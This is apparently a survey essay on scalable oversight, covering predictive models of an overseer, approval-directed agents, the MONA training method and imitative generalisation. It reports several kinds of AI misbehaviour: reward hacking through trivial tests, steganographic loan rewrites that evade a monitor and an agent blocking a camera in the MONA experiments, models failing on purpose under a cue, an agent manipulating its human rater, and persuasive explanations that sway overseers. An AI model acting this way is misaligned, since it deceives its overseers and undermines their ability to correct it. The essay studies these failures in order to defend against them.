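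Asking the experts to predict the person's answers jointly doesn't help much. An expert can assign the right probabilities to each answer but be wrong about how the answers depend on each other, and it will still pass every single-question test. To expose the error, the developer would have to ask her many questions together, and the number of possible combinations is enormous.

A large tree of predicted answers therefore behaves like a team of people who are each slightly different versions of the overseer. That may be good enough, since people with slightly different views can still work together, but the team's conclusion may differ from that of a tree of exact copies. A check that compares two answers to the same question may also fail only because two versions of the overseer disagree.

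### Errors across many steps

A predictor that is wrong 2% of the time works well for short computations but not for long ones. A question with two sub-questions, each of which has two more, involves seven steps in total. If errors are independent, all seven are correct with probability 0.98⁷, or about 0.87. With ten levels instead of three, there are 1,023 steps, and the probability that all are correct is about one in a billion.

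Taking a majority vote among several predictions at each step makes errors much less likely. With three independent predictions, a step fails only when at least two are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.0012. The probability that all 1,023 steps are correct is then about 0.30. Using five predictions per step raises this to about 0.92, but takes five times as much compute as using one.

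As before, though, voting only removes errors that the voters don't share. Suppose a quarter of the errors come from questions on which every prediction is wrong in the same way. Voting then can't reduce the error rate below 0.5% per step, so the chance of completing 1,023 steps without an error is less than 1%.

However, a single wrong step doesn't always spoil the result. If two copies give conflicting answers about whether chapter 7 supports the summary, the overseer will probably check again. Similarly, the hand-written algorithms of 2018 returned a question mark when the replies were inconsistent or inconclusive.

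Christiano and colleagues also measured how accuracy changed with depth in the permutation puzzle. X was always less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on questions at one depth than X was one level shallower, because it needed several correct replies from X at once. These losses were small enough for X to learn the puzzle, but 63 repeats of a shuffle need only about six levels of halving, and every lookup was guaranteed to be correct.

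### Failures too rare to appear in training

Random checks often miss rare disasters, as with the ten misjudged dam summaries, and training on randomly drawn cases has the same weakness.

Suppose a developer has N training cases and the model gives a disastrous answer once in every 10N cases on average. The chance of seeing no disastrous answers in the N training cases is (1 − 1/(10N))ᴺ, or about 0.90. The chance of at least one in the next 10N cases is about 0.63. If N is 100,000, the model fails this way once in a million cases, and the developer probably won't see a failure until after release, when one will probably occur within the first million uses.

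Testing for longer takes a lot of work. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the developer would need about 30N cases, thirty times the size of the training set and three times the number she expects in the period she is worried about. The person also has to examine each case, because a disastrous answer might look fine at a glance.

Voting will almost always remove purely random failures, but not failures that a particular sort of question triggers. A model could also behave well throughout training and then fail on purpose, either at a rate too low for anyone to notice or only when it recognises some cue. Random tests can't rule this out, so a developer would have to search for the questions that trigger failures. If the model then learns from the results, the process is called adversarial training.

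The panel of experts allows a partial defence. For each possible answer, the system can take the lowest probability that any expert with a good record gives it, then rescale so the probabilities add up to one. A single bad expert then can't make a disastrous answer likely, though this again assumes that the right expert is still on the panel and considers that answer unlikely.

### How well models predict people now

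Researchers have recently measured how well language models predict people's answers, mostly in surveys and psychology experiments. Accuracy depends heavily on how similar the new questions are to the ones the model has already seen people answer.

Centaur is one of the more successful models trained to predict people's choices. Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 experiments. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly picks one of two slot machines and sees what it pays. The researchers held out 10% of the participants for testing. Centaur's average log score on their choices was −0.44, compared with −0.58 for Llama without the extra training and −0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for individual tasks. This means that Centaur gave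 the choice a person actually made a probability of roughly 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models.

In *Centaur*, an earlier draft of the same work, Binz, Akata and colleagues measured prediction on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Centaur model scored 0.50 on new participants in familiar experiments but only 0.18 on logical reasoning, which its training data had left out. Llama without the extra training scored 0.36 and 0.05 on the same two tests, so the extra training helped about as much in both cases. Logical reasoning answers may be harder to predict.

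Centaur was trained on data from many people, and its information about a test participant was mainly her earlier choices in the same experiment. A "digital twin" is closer to a model of one overseer. It is a language model given a long record of one person's answers, and it then answers new questions as that person would.

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions each over several weeks. They gave a language model most of each person's answers and had it predict the rest, which came from well-known experiments on biases in judgement and from a set of shopping choices. A prediction scored 100% if it matched the person's answer exactly, and less the further it was from that answer. The model's predictions averaged 71.7%, while random guessing would have averaged 59.2%. When people answered the same questions again weeks later, their new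 answers matched their original ones with an average score of 81.7%.

Toubia and colleagues point out that the twins reached about 88% of the people's own consistency. That figure overstates how well the twins predict, because random guessing already reaches 72%. The twins covered 12.5 of the 22.5 points between guessing and the people's own consistency, or a little over half. The same caution applies to an often-quoted result from Park and colleagues (2024), whose interview-based twins reached 85% of people's own consistency on a large social survey.

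In the most demanding test, described in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back to answer new questions. These came from 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a particular article. The digital twins were hardly more accurate than a model given only each person's demographic details, and the difference was not statistically significant.

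| Test | Predictor | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Binz and colleagues: familiar experiments, new people (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.50 | Llama without extra training 0.36; specialised models 0.32 |
| Binz and colleagues: logical reasoning (same scale) | 0.18 | Llama without extra training 0.05 |
| Toubia and colleagues: well-known experiments and shopping choices | 71.7% | Random guessing 59.2%; the same people asked again 81.7% |
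| Peng and colleagues: 19 new studies | 74.8% | Demographic details only 74.6%; no personal information 73.4%; random guessing 62.9% |

The twins did somewhat better at ranking people. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. It averaged 0.20 when the twins had the full record, 0.15 when they had only demographic details, and 0.08 when they had no personal information. Twins can improve on this measure without becoming more accurate. For example, if two people answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale, predicting 3 and 5 ranks them correctly but is as far off on average as predicting 3 for both.

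A developer could correct for a predictor that is consistently too high or too low, as long as it puts cases in roughly the right order. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examines how much human data this could save. The method averages the model's predictions over many cases, then adds a correction from the cases that people have also answered. If n cases have human answers, N others have only predictions, and the correlation between predictions and human answers is ρ, the predictions can reduce the variance of the estimated average by at most a fraction ρ²/(1 + n/N).

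Suppose the dam overseer rates 100 summaries, a model predicts her ratings of another 9,900, and the developer wants to estimate her average rating. If the correlation between the model's predictions and her ratings is 0.9, the estimate is about as precise as one from 505 of her ratings without the model. If the correlation is 0.2, it is about as precise as one from 104.

Wang and colleagues found even weaker correlations when they reanalysed 12 comparisons from the twin data. They tested whether a twin could predict who would answer unusually high or low among people who saw the same version of a question. The median correlation was 0.028. In one famous experiment, the wording of a choice shifted the twins' answers by about as much as it shifted people's, but the correlation between individuals' answers and their twins' was only 0.003.

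Better models haven't clearly solved this. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the survey data, and Centaur, but got their best overall results from ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Wang and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.4 on questions about political opponents, where a person's party should be a strong clue. Newer models did better on some measures, but not reliably on those of how much human effort they would save. Stronger models have come out since and might do better.

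The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, use a person's Facebook posts to fill in a personality questionnaire. Reading the posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and the models often gave middling answers for people with extreme traits. Such a model would therefore be likely to get the judgement of an overseer with unusual habits wrong, such as the flood engineer who always opens the annexes first.

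Twins also tend to be too well informed. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number, 54, so they did not show the bias that the question produces in people. About 45% of the people refused a hypothetical vaccine that was half as likely to kill them as the flu it prevented, compared with 4% of the twins.

None of these studies tested exactly the kind of prediction an amplification scheme needs. The twin studies tested whether a model could predict a person's view on one subject from their answers on others. A model of the dam overseer would be trained on hundreds or thousands of her judgements of summaries, and would then predict her judgements of other summaries. That should be much easier, and Centaur's results on familiar experiments are some evidence that it is. The twin studies are more relevant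 to a developer who hopes that a model trained on extensive data about the overseer can predict her judgement on a kind of question she has never answered.

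## Predicting which actions the person would approve

A predictor of the overseer's judgement can also be used to choose what an AI system does next. In 2014 Christiano described an agent built this way, which he called approval-directed. For each available action, the agent estimates the rating that a person, Hugh, would give the action if he considered it at length. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. ("At length" could mean an hour or a year, and the agent's behaviour might depend on which.)

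Suppose the dam overseer's assistant can send its summary to the dam's owner, go back and read the annexes, or ask the overseer what to do. If it predicts that she would rate these actions 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, it reads the annexes. The assistant compares only predicted ratings, so outcomes such as the dam's safety affect its choice only because she gives higher ratings to actions she expects to turn out well.

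Christiano contrasted this with a goal-directed agent, which picks whatever action best achieves a specified outcome. If the developer specifies the wrong outcome, a capable goal-directed agent has a reason to hide the mistake, since a correction would stop it from achieving that outcome. He expected approval-directed agents to fail more gently. If Hugh didn't care and rated actions superficially, the agent would do half-hearted work, and Hugh would soon notice unless he had approved of actions that concealed the problem. The agent would also fix flaws in its own design if Hugh approved of that.

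The drawback is that the agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and Hugh. In chess, it would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano's answer is amplification, which is meant to improve Hugh's judgement along with the agent's abilities.

### Choosing the top-rated action

An imitator does what Hugh would do, while an approval-directed agent can also act on a plan that he would recognise as good but wouldn't have thought of. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim. Suppose an expert scores each action by its immediate reward plus the total reward she would expect if she took over afterwards. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action earns at least as much reward, on average, as a perfect copy of the expert, because the expert's own choice is always among the options. But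 the reward is whatever the system measures, so the proof doesn't show that the agent's actions are better in any other sense.

As with summaries chosen for their ratings, the top-rated action may be one that Hugh has misjudged, and this becomes more likely as the agent considers more options. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is a harmful one that he would mistakenly rate at 0.95, and that he would rate no good action above 0.9. An agent that draws ten actions at random and takes the top-rated one will choose a harmful action about 1% of the time. This rises to 63% with 1,000 draws and to more than 99% with 5,000, even though Hugh's ratings are equally accurate in all three cases.

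The scale Hugh uses to rate actions matters too. In another of Christiano's examples, the agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. It expects Hugh to know whether the bridge will collapse. If Hugh always gives the best option 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent crosses. This is a bad decision if a collapse would be fatal and the detour takes only ten minutes.

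Hugh can fix this by making his ratings reflect the stakes. Say he still gives 0 for crossing a bridge that collapses and 1 for avoiding it, but gives the detour a rating of x when the bridge is safe. The detour's expected rating is then 0.99x + 0.01, which exceeds the 0.99 expected for crossing only if x is above about 0.99. A predictor that was off by 0.02 could easily reverse the decision, so a scale that allows large negative ratings might be safer.

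### Why a predicted rating is harder to manipulate

A system that maximises the ratings it receives gains from anything that raises them, including tampering with the person who gives them. Christiano compared four ratings to explain how an approval-directed agent differs. The values here are invented.

| | Rating for doing nothing | Rating for hacking Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is now | 0.8 | 0.1 |
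| Hugh after the agent has hacked him | 0.1 | 1.0 |

An AI that maximises the ratings it receives will hack Hugh, because he would give it 1.0 once hacked but only 0.8 if it did nothing.

The approval-directed agent doesn't compare those two numbers. It asks what Hugh will say about each action, and it doesn't assume that he'll be in a different condition depending on which action it is evaluating. It may still be unsure which condition he will be in, since that depends on what it ends up doing. Let h be the probability it assigns to hacking him. Its estimates are:

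- Doing nothing: 0.8(1 − h) + 0.1h = 0.8 − 0.7h
- Hacking: 0.1(1 − h) + 1.0h = 0.1 + 0.9h

Hacking has the higher estimate only if 1.6h > 0.7, or h > 0.4375. The agent therefore hacks Hugh only if it already thinks it is more than about 44% likely to hack him.

Christiano seems to have accidentally swapped two probabilities in the formula he wrote in an online exchange. The formula weights the unhacked Hugh's ratings by the probability of hacking and the hacked Hugh's ratings by the probability of not hacking. With the values above, the agent would then hack only if h was below about 56%, which contradicts his next statement, that the agent hacks if the probability is high enough.

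He also gave a simpler case, in which action X makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but in every condition he rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. If Hugh would normally give X 0.5 and Y 0.6, an agent that maximises the ratings it receives chooses X, because X then receives 0.7. The approval-directed agent chooses Y, because Hugh rates it 0.1 higher than X whether or not his ratings have gone up. To learn this, the agent needs Hugh to rate some actions that it didn't take.

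The protection is incomplete, because the agent's prediction about itself can be self-fulfilling. If the agent is sure that it will hack Hugh, it expects the hacked Hugh's ratings to count and so hacks him, but if it is sure that it won't, it doesn't. Both predictions are consistent, much as any answer is a fixed point when a person copies J's answers. Christiano thought the main remaining danger came from outsiders, who might displace Hugh and then enter high ratings for the actions that had helped them do it.

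He relied more on two other safeguards. The first keeps each action too small to amount to a whole plan for seizing control. The second defines approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action hadn't happened. Under that definition, only the first row of the table counts, and doing nothing scores higher, 0.8 to 0.1, whatever the agent predicts about itself.

### Putting the present overseer inside the agent

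Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, restated the idea without relying on amplification and distillation, which he doesn't expect to produce very powerful systems. He follows Abram Demski, who compared approval-directed agents with an older proposal for stopping an agent from rewriting its own goals. An agent that tries to get a high output from its utility function, the formula that scores outcomes, has a reason to edit the formula. If it instead uses its current formula to judge every plan, including the plan to edit, editing usually scores badly. Similarly, an agent that uses the current human to judge every plan will usually give a low score to brainwashing her, because she hasn't been brainwashed yet.

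Byrnes notes that an actual person can't inspect the plans, because there may be billions or trillions of them, and they will be expressed in concepts that the AI has learned and people can't easily read. The agent therefore needs a learned substitute for the person, and its judgments may differ from hers. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested give some reason to worry, since on new kinds of questions they hardly did better than predictions based on demographic details. A search over a trillion plans would also be a much harsher test than a survey, because it would favour plans that the substitute rates too highly.

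The other difficulty is that even a perfect substitute knows only what the person knows. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. The overseer doesn't know what this means, so a faithful copy of her can't judge whether it is a good plan. One commenter suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated person can understand, since it must have built the new concept out of simpler ones. That might work for honest explanations, but it would also give the AI practice at making plans sound convincing.

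Byrnes thinks human pride shows that the basic mechanism can work. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval and might be able to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it now, before being deceived, and the plan becomes unattractive. Byrnes acknowledges that Alex may go ahead anyway if he has strong enough reasons.

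Another commenter objected that nothing corrects imagined approval when it drifts away from what is good. The commenter also doubted that imagined approval is the main motivation for people doing hard-to-check work, such as philosophy, since they mostly seem to want approval from real people. Byrnes replied that his argument only needs some people to act this way sometimes, since that shows a brain can do it. He doesn't claim to know how to build it into an AI. His analogy also barely addresses the second difficulty, since an admired person can influence how honestly a physicist works without being able to judge the physics.

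### Experiments with approval in place of outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues turned a similar idea into a training method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early action if it leads to high rewards later, whether or not anyone understands why it helped. MONA gives an action credit only for its immediate reward and for an approval score, which is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to give this score without seeing what the action leads to.

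The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score for undesired behaviour through a series of steps, at least two of which are necessary but not enough by themselves.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to write ten tests for a small programming problem and then write code that passed them. They told the model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it was too good at these problems to learn much. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA version got lower scores in training but did better on separate, high-quality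 tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model gained 1 point for a right decision and lost 1 for a wrong one, so its best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

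With ordinary training, the model scored higher than that. It had learned to write gloomier descriptions of applicants whose nationality the data marked for rejection, and then to use that tone when deciding. The monitor gave almost no penalties. The MONA version scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its score.

In a variation on this experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval score for the rewritten application. The hacking came back, because the model learned to slant its wording in ways that influenced the frozen copy. Approval therefore has to depend on whether an action looks good in advance, because an overseer who simulates the consequences and rates the result can bring the hacking back.

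Delegating the estimate to a better predictor has a similar risk. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an overseer who uses a prediction market to estimate how well a rewritten loan application will do. The traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without telling the overseer that anything is wrong. If the traders had to predict the overseer's own rating instead, the hidden signal would help only if she would have approved of it.

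The third experiment used a simple computer game on a small grid. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game once it saw a box go in. The agent could score twice by blocking the camera with a box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. The agent trained in the ordinary way cheated in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of games.

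None of these experiments used a person's approval or a prediction of it. The scores came from another model or, in the grid game, from an exact calculation based on an agent known to behave well. Heath replaced that calculation with two small classifiers. One estimated how likely a move was to belong to intended behaviour, and the other how likely it was to belong to cheating. The approval score was the difference between these estimates. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games.

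Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. The new runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. The agent may have needed more training, so the result is weak evidence for or against learned approval.

MONA also leaves some of the manipulation problem unsolved. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their agent no longer has an incentive to influence future rewards. However, it can still gain approval for its current action by making the action look better to a human rater than it is. The method does not prevent cheating within a single step either. In the programming experiment, a model could still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The developer has to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

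Like Christiano's agent, an agent trained with MONA gives up good plans when the overseer can't see their point. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by AlphaGo that top Go players first took for a blunder. In January 2025, they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought those systems were weak enough for developers to notice and correct most reward hacking.

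### Taking the rater's beliefs into account

Sometimes the overseer gives a bad action a high rating because she is wrong about what the system did. A developer could try to work out what she believed when she gave the rating, and use that to interpret the rating. Lang and Forré explore this approach in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025).

An example with the dam summaries shows why it could help. Suppose the overseer values a faithful summary at a and an unfaithful one at b. If she thinks a summary has probability p of being faithful, she rates it pa + (1 − p)b. She gives one summary 0.83 when p is 0.9 and another 0.38 when p is 0.4, so a must be 0.92 and b must be 0.02. If the system detects that the first summary is actually unfaithful, it can score that summary 0.02 instead of 0.83.

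The correction depends on getting her beliefs right. If the developer assumed she was certain that the first summary was faithful and that the second wasn't, he would conclude that a = 0.83 and b = 0.38, and so think she minds unfaithful summaries much less than she does. If she had put p at 0.6 for every summary, he could learn from her ratings only the value of 0.6a + 0.4b, which many pairs of a and b would fit.

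This approach goes beyond approval-direction by trying to predict the rating she would give if she had the system's information, rather than the rating she would actually give. That could partly address Byrnes's second difficulty, but only if the system uses its own information about the summary and not what she would believe about it, a failure known as human simulation.

### Ratings given after reading the model's case

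Overseers often need a model to explain its proposal before they can judge it. Farquhar and colleagues allow for such explanations in MONA, but warn that explanations can make single-step reward hacking more likely. Christiano's safeguards don't remove the problem, because they deal with actions that would change Hugh once the agent carried them out, whereas a misleading explanation can change his rating before the agent acts.

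A commenter on Christiano's proposal described an extreme version in which a computer simulates Hugh perfectly, shows each simulated copy a detailed description of a possible action, and carries out the highest-rated action. With enough options to search, the computer would find a description that brainwashes Hugh into approving. Christiano replied that such an action needn't have bad consequences when carried out, since the harm is in the description. He also said that Hugh should be smarter than whatever generates the options, though he accepted that a long enough search would find actions that Hugh misjudges even if the generator was stupid.

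Recent experiments suggest that the milder version is a practical concern. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, were paid to research them, and could win up to £1,000.

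The debaters moved people's ratings by an average of 8.3 points compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. In pooled data from this experiment and a second one, 48% of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

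Much of the advantage seems to come from how much information an AI can provide. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply, and the debaters 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them.

These participants were giving opinions on policy, where there is often no correct answer, whereas an overseer checks the AI's own work. The AI systems also had instructions to persuade, which an assistant explaining its summary would not normally have. But a model trained to get high ratings has an incentive to persuade even if nobody tells it to. If the dam overseer rates summaries only after reading the model's case for them, the predictor learns to output her rating after persuasion.

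Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied a situation closer to the overseer's. They gave 106 people 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, with its reasoning, and knew that these answers were usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer.

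The participants answered about 74% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 alone got 75% right. Half of them had also received research advice from GPT-4, which didn't help overall. The participants were not experts, and many of the questions would have taken longer than 20 minutes to settle. But an overseer checking a model that knows more than she does is often in much the same position.

The dam overseer could rate each summary before and after reading the model's case, which would at least show how much the case changed her rating. The developer could also limit the length of the case. In the persuasion experiments, limiting the AI's length and speed reduced its persuasiveness to that of a coached debater, who still moved people by almost 10 points. A strict limit might also leave no room for evidence she needs, such as the table in the annex.

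## Getting human answers in the setting where the model will be used

The digital twins hardly did better than demographic details on new questions, which are often the ones a developer most wants answered. For example, a developer might have an archive of a million summaries of old dam reports, where engineers have since established which summaries were faithful. The developer now also has 20,000 summaries of tunnel reports that nobody has checked. The labelled archive is the source data, D, and the tunnel summaries are the target setting, D*.

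The obvious approach, training a network on D and running it on D*, may give quite different answers from those of a sensible person who had studied D. Many rules can fit D equally well, and details of the training method decide which one the network learns. It might be the rule that needs the smallest weights, or the one that the training algorithm reaches most easily. Christiano argues in *Learning the prior* (2020) that this makes networks need more data than they should, and that it is also a safety problem, because a network can generalise to new cases in ways nobody wanted.

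His alternative assumes that a person who has the lessons of D can give good answers on cases from D*. If she can, the developer draws a random sample of tunnel summaries, collects her judgements, and trains a model to predict them. The model only has to generalise from some tunnel summaries to others from the same pool, while the person does the harder job of working out what the dam archive implies about tunnels.

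### From a small archive to a large one

Christiano starts with the case where D and D* are both small. His example is forecasting, with recent forecasts as D and questions about the years ahead as D*. A person can study all of D and then answer every question in D* herself, so machine learning isn't needed.

In the next case, D* is larger but D is still small. If the archive held only 300 summaries, the overseer could study them all and then judge, say, 400 tunnel summaries picked at random. A model trained on those judgements would predict the overseer's judgements of the other 19,600. This also works with a larger archive if only a small part of it is relevant to each new case.

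A commenter on the post asked whether this only moves the problem, since the model that predicts the person is also a network with the same odd bias toward certain rules. Christiano replied that the developer can draw as many samples from D* as he can pay for, and that networks do fine when they are trained and used on the same distribution. He accepted that this only ensures good average quality, so the rare failures discussed earlier could still occur. But he thought the developer would be in a much better position, because without human answers on D*, nobody can tell whether a particular output is good or bad, and even a perfect method for finding rare failures would not help.

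The hard case is an archive too large for anyone to read, such as a million dam summaries. The overseer could instead read a few pages that sum up its lessons. Christiano calls this background text Z. It might include a note that serious qualifications tend to be in the annexes, an estimate of how often summaries leave them out, and advice on which chapters to check first. She takes Z as given and uses it to judge tunnel summaries.

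### How the developer finds Z

The developer wants a Z that explains the labels in D and that a person would also have found believable before seeing D. Christiano combines the two in one score and looks for the Z that makes it as high as possible:

log Prior(Z) + the sum over all (x, y) in D of log f(y | x, Z)

Prior(Z) is the probability the person gives Z before seeing any data. The model f predicts how likely she would think label y is for case x if everything in Z were true. Adding log probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so this is Bayes' rule without the normalizing constant. The highest-scoring text is the one she would consider most probable if she could update on every case in the archive. In practice she looks at only one case at a time.

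Another commenter worried that f would learn facts about the data itself, making Z largely unnecessary. Christiano answered that this wouldn't help f in training, because f is trained to predict the person's answer given Z, not the labels in D. A fact about dam summaries can improve the score only if it is in Z, where it changes what the person would say. He accepted a comparison with computer programs, in which the person is the programming language and Z is the program.

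Beth Barnes worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI and called it imitative generalisation. Her post *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* sets out a simplified version without amplification:

1. People say how plausible various candidate texts are. They also say how plausible a label is for a case in D, assuming a given text. One model learns to predict the judgements about texts, and another learns to predict the judgements about labels.
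2. The developer uses these two models to search for the Z with the highest score.
3. As the search reaches new kinds of text, people judge those as well, and the developer retrains both models on the new judgements. Neither model should have to score a text unlike the ones it learned from.
4. People receive the winning text and a sample of cases from D*, and say how plausible each label is. A model learns to predict these answers and then labels the rest of D*.

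Every model in this procedure is trained on the same kind of input it will later handle. Only people take the step from D to D*, when they read Z and apply it to a new case.

The procedure picks a single best text, Z, which may not be quite what Christiano wanted. He hoped Z would express a full range of uncertainty, for example by giving a range for a number instead of a single value. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that every concrete description of the scheme ends with the single most probable Z. If ten quite different guides to the archive scored about the same, the people judging tunnels would see only one and would probably be too confident.

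### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the scheme with pictures of dogs. The labellers know what dogs look like but can't name all the breeds. Every husky in D is on snow, while some in D* are on grass. Two rules fit D equally well. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and the other is that a picture with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky.

A network trained on D might learn either rule. People find the rule about wolf-like dogs much more believable, even if they have never heard of huskies, because they expect the name of a breed to describe the dog and not the ground. With invented numbers and natural logarithms, the scores could look like this:

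| Rule in Z | Log prior | Fit to D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf-like dog | −5 | −10 | −15 |
| White lower half of the image | −12 | −10 | −22 |

The rule about wolf-like dogs scores 7 higher, which means odds of e⁷, or about 1,100 to 1. The labellers then see a husky on grass, read that huskies look like wolves, and give the right answer.

To overtake it, the snow rule would have to improve its fit from −10 to better than −3. If D contains 1,000 pictures, that is a small improvement: the probability the rule gives the correct label on a typical picture would have to rise from about 99% to more than about 99.7%. The prior counts only once, while the fit adds up over every picture. With 100,000 pictures, the snow rule would win if its fit were better by more than 0.00007 per picture. So in a large data set, people's prior can only decide between rules that fit almost equally well.

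That is enough for the huskies, because nothing in D separates the two rules. A single husky on grass in D would also be enough to decide between them. If the snow rule gave that picture a 1% chance of showing a husky, its fit would fall by about 4.6. Problems arise when the background in D does help predict the label. Suppose D also contains malamutes, which look much like huskies, and most of them were photographed on grass. A text that mentions snow would then fit better, and it would be correct about D. The labellers would have to realise for themselves that the advice about snow no longer applies to D*.

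The example also needs numbers that people can't easily supply. Nobody can say offhand that a rule has a log prior of −12, so Barnes would ask people which of two texts is more plausible and derive scores from their choices. But if all 200 labellers choose the rule about wolf-like dogs, their answers don't show whether its log prior is higher by 7 or by 70. The size of the difference matters because the developer has to add the log prior to the measure of how well the rule fits the data.

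Barnes admits that nobody would need the scheme for dogs. The labellers could look at the pictures in D or buy a book about breeds. The scheme becomes useful when the connection between cases and labels is too complicated for people to learn from a few examples, but then it is also doubtful that a few pages could explain the connection.

### Whether people can use what a network learns

For the scheme to compete with ordinary training, Z has to contain roughly everything useful that a network would learn from D, in a form that a person can apply. Text is the natural first choice, but it leaves a lot out. Barnes notes that showing someone pictures of different dog breeds is probably a much better way to teach them than describing the breeds in words. Adding diagrams to Z would help with dogs, but it's less clear what would help with protein folding, where people have no visual instinct to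 rely on. Christiano concedes that a forecaster who reads a few pages about D won't do as well as one who has practised on it for years.

Barnes's second option is an annotated network. The developer starts with a network trained on D and adds notes about its parts, such as "neuron 327 responds to dog ears". The search then adjusts the weights and the notes together. A labeller who accepts the notes can run the network on a new picture and see which features it detects.

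Barnes imagines a blind person labelling pictures. Given only text, this person would need instructions for calculating the edges of shapes from individual pixels. An annotated network would do that low-level work, so the person could learn that its detectors for pointed ears and a fluffy coat are active, and reason from there.

However, the notes might be wrong. If someone labels the snow detector "husky", the network fits D exactly as well as before, so only the prior can count against the wrong label. A person who examined the connections might see that the "husky" neuron fires whenever there is snow, regardless of ears, tail or coat, and conclude that the note is implausible. It is reasonable to hope that people could do this for a few neurons, but nobody knows whether they could do it for a network with billions of weights.

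Barnes compares this version with a proposal called Microscope AI, in which researchers train a network, study what it has learned, and use those lessons without running the network on real tasks. Imitative generalisation would search directly for something people can understand, instead of training a network first and interpreting it afterwards. Both depend on the knowledge existing in a form people can understand. Some encouraging evidence comes from vision. The team behind OpenAI's Microscope, a collection of images showing what neurons in several networks respond to, learned a lot from it about how to tell dog breeds apart.

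A third form of Z is meant for knowledge that would take trillions of words to write out. Nobody could write that much, so Christiano suggests training a model to produce the parts that someone asks for. He doubts that Z could work as one long flat text and prefers a tree, in which the model explains each idea in terms of slightly simpler ideas, and explains those in turn, until it reaches something a person can read. The overseer can explore the tree with help from amplification. Alternatively, two models can debate what Z implies about a case, citing short passages from it.

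Searching for the best tree is much harder than searching for a few good pages. Christiano suggests giving each tree a short numerical code, which the model expands on request, and searching over the codes. The developer would end up with a list of numbers that people could understand only by having the model expand it, so they would need good reason to trust that model.

### How believable is a library?

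Judging a single case may require reading only a small part of Z. Someone looking at a photo of a husky, for example, needs only the passages about similar dogs. Prior(Z), however, is a judgement about the whole text. *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), by Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger, is about this problem, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains it in detail.

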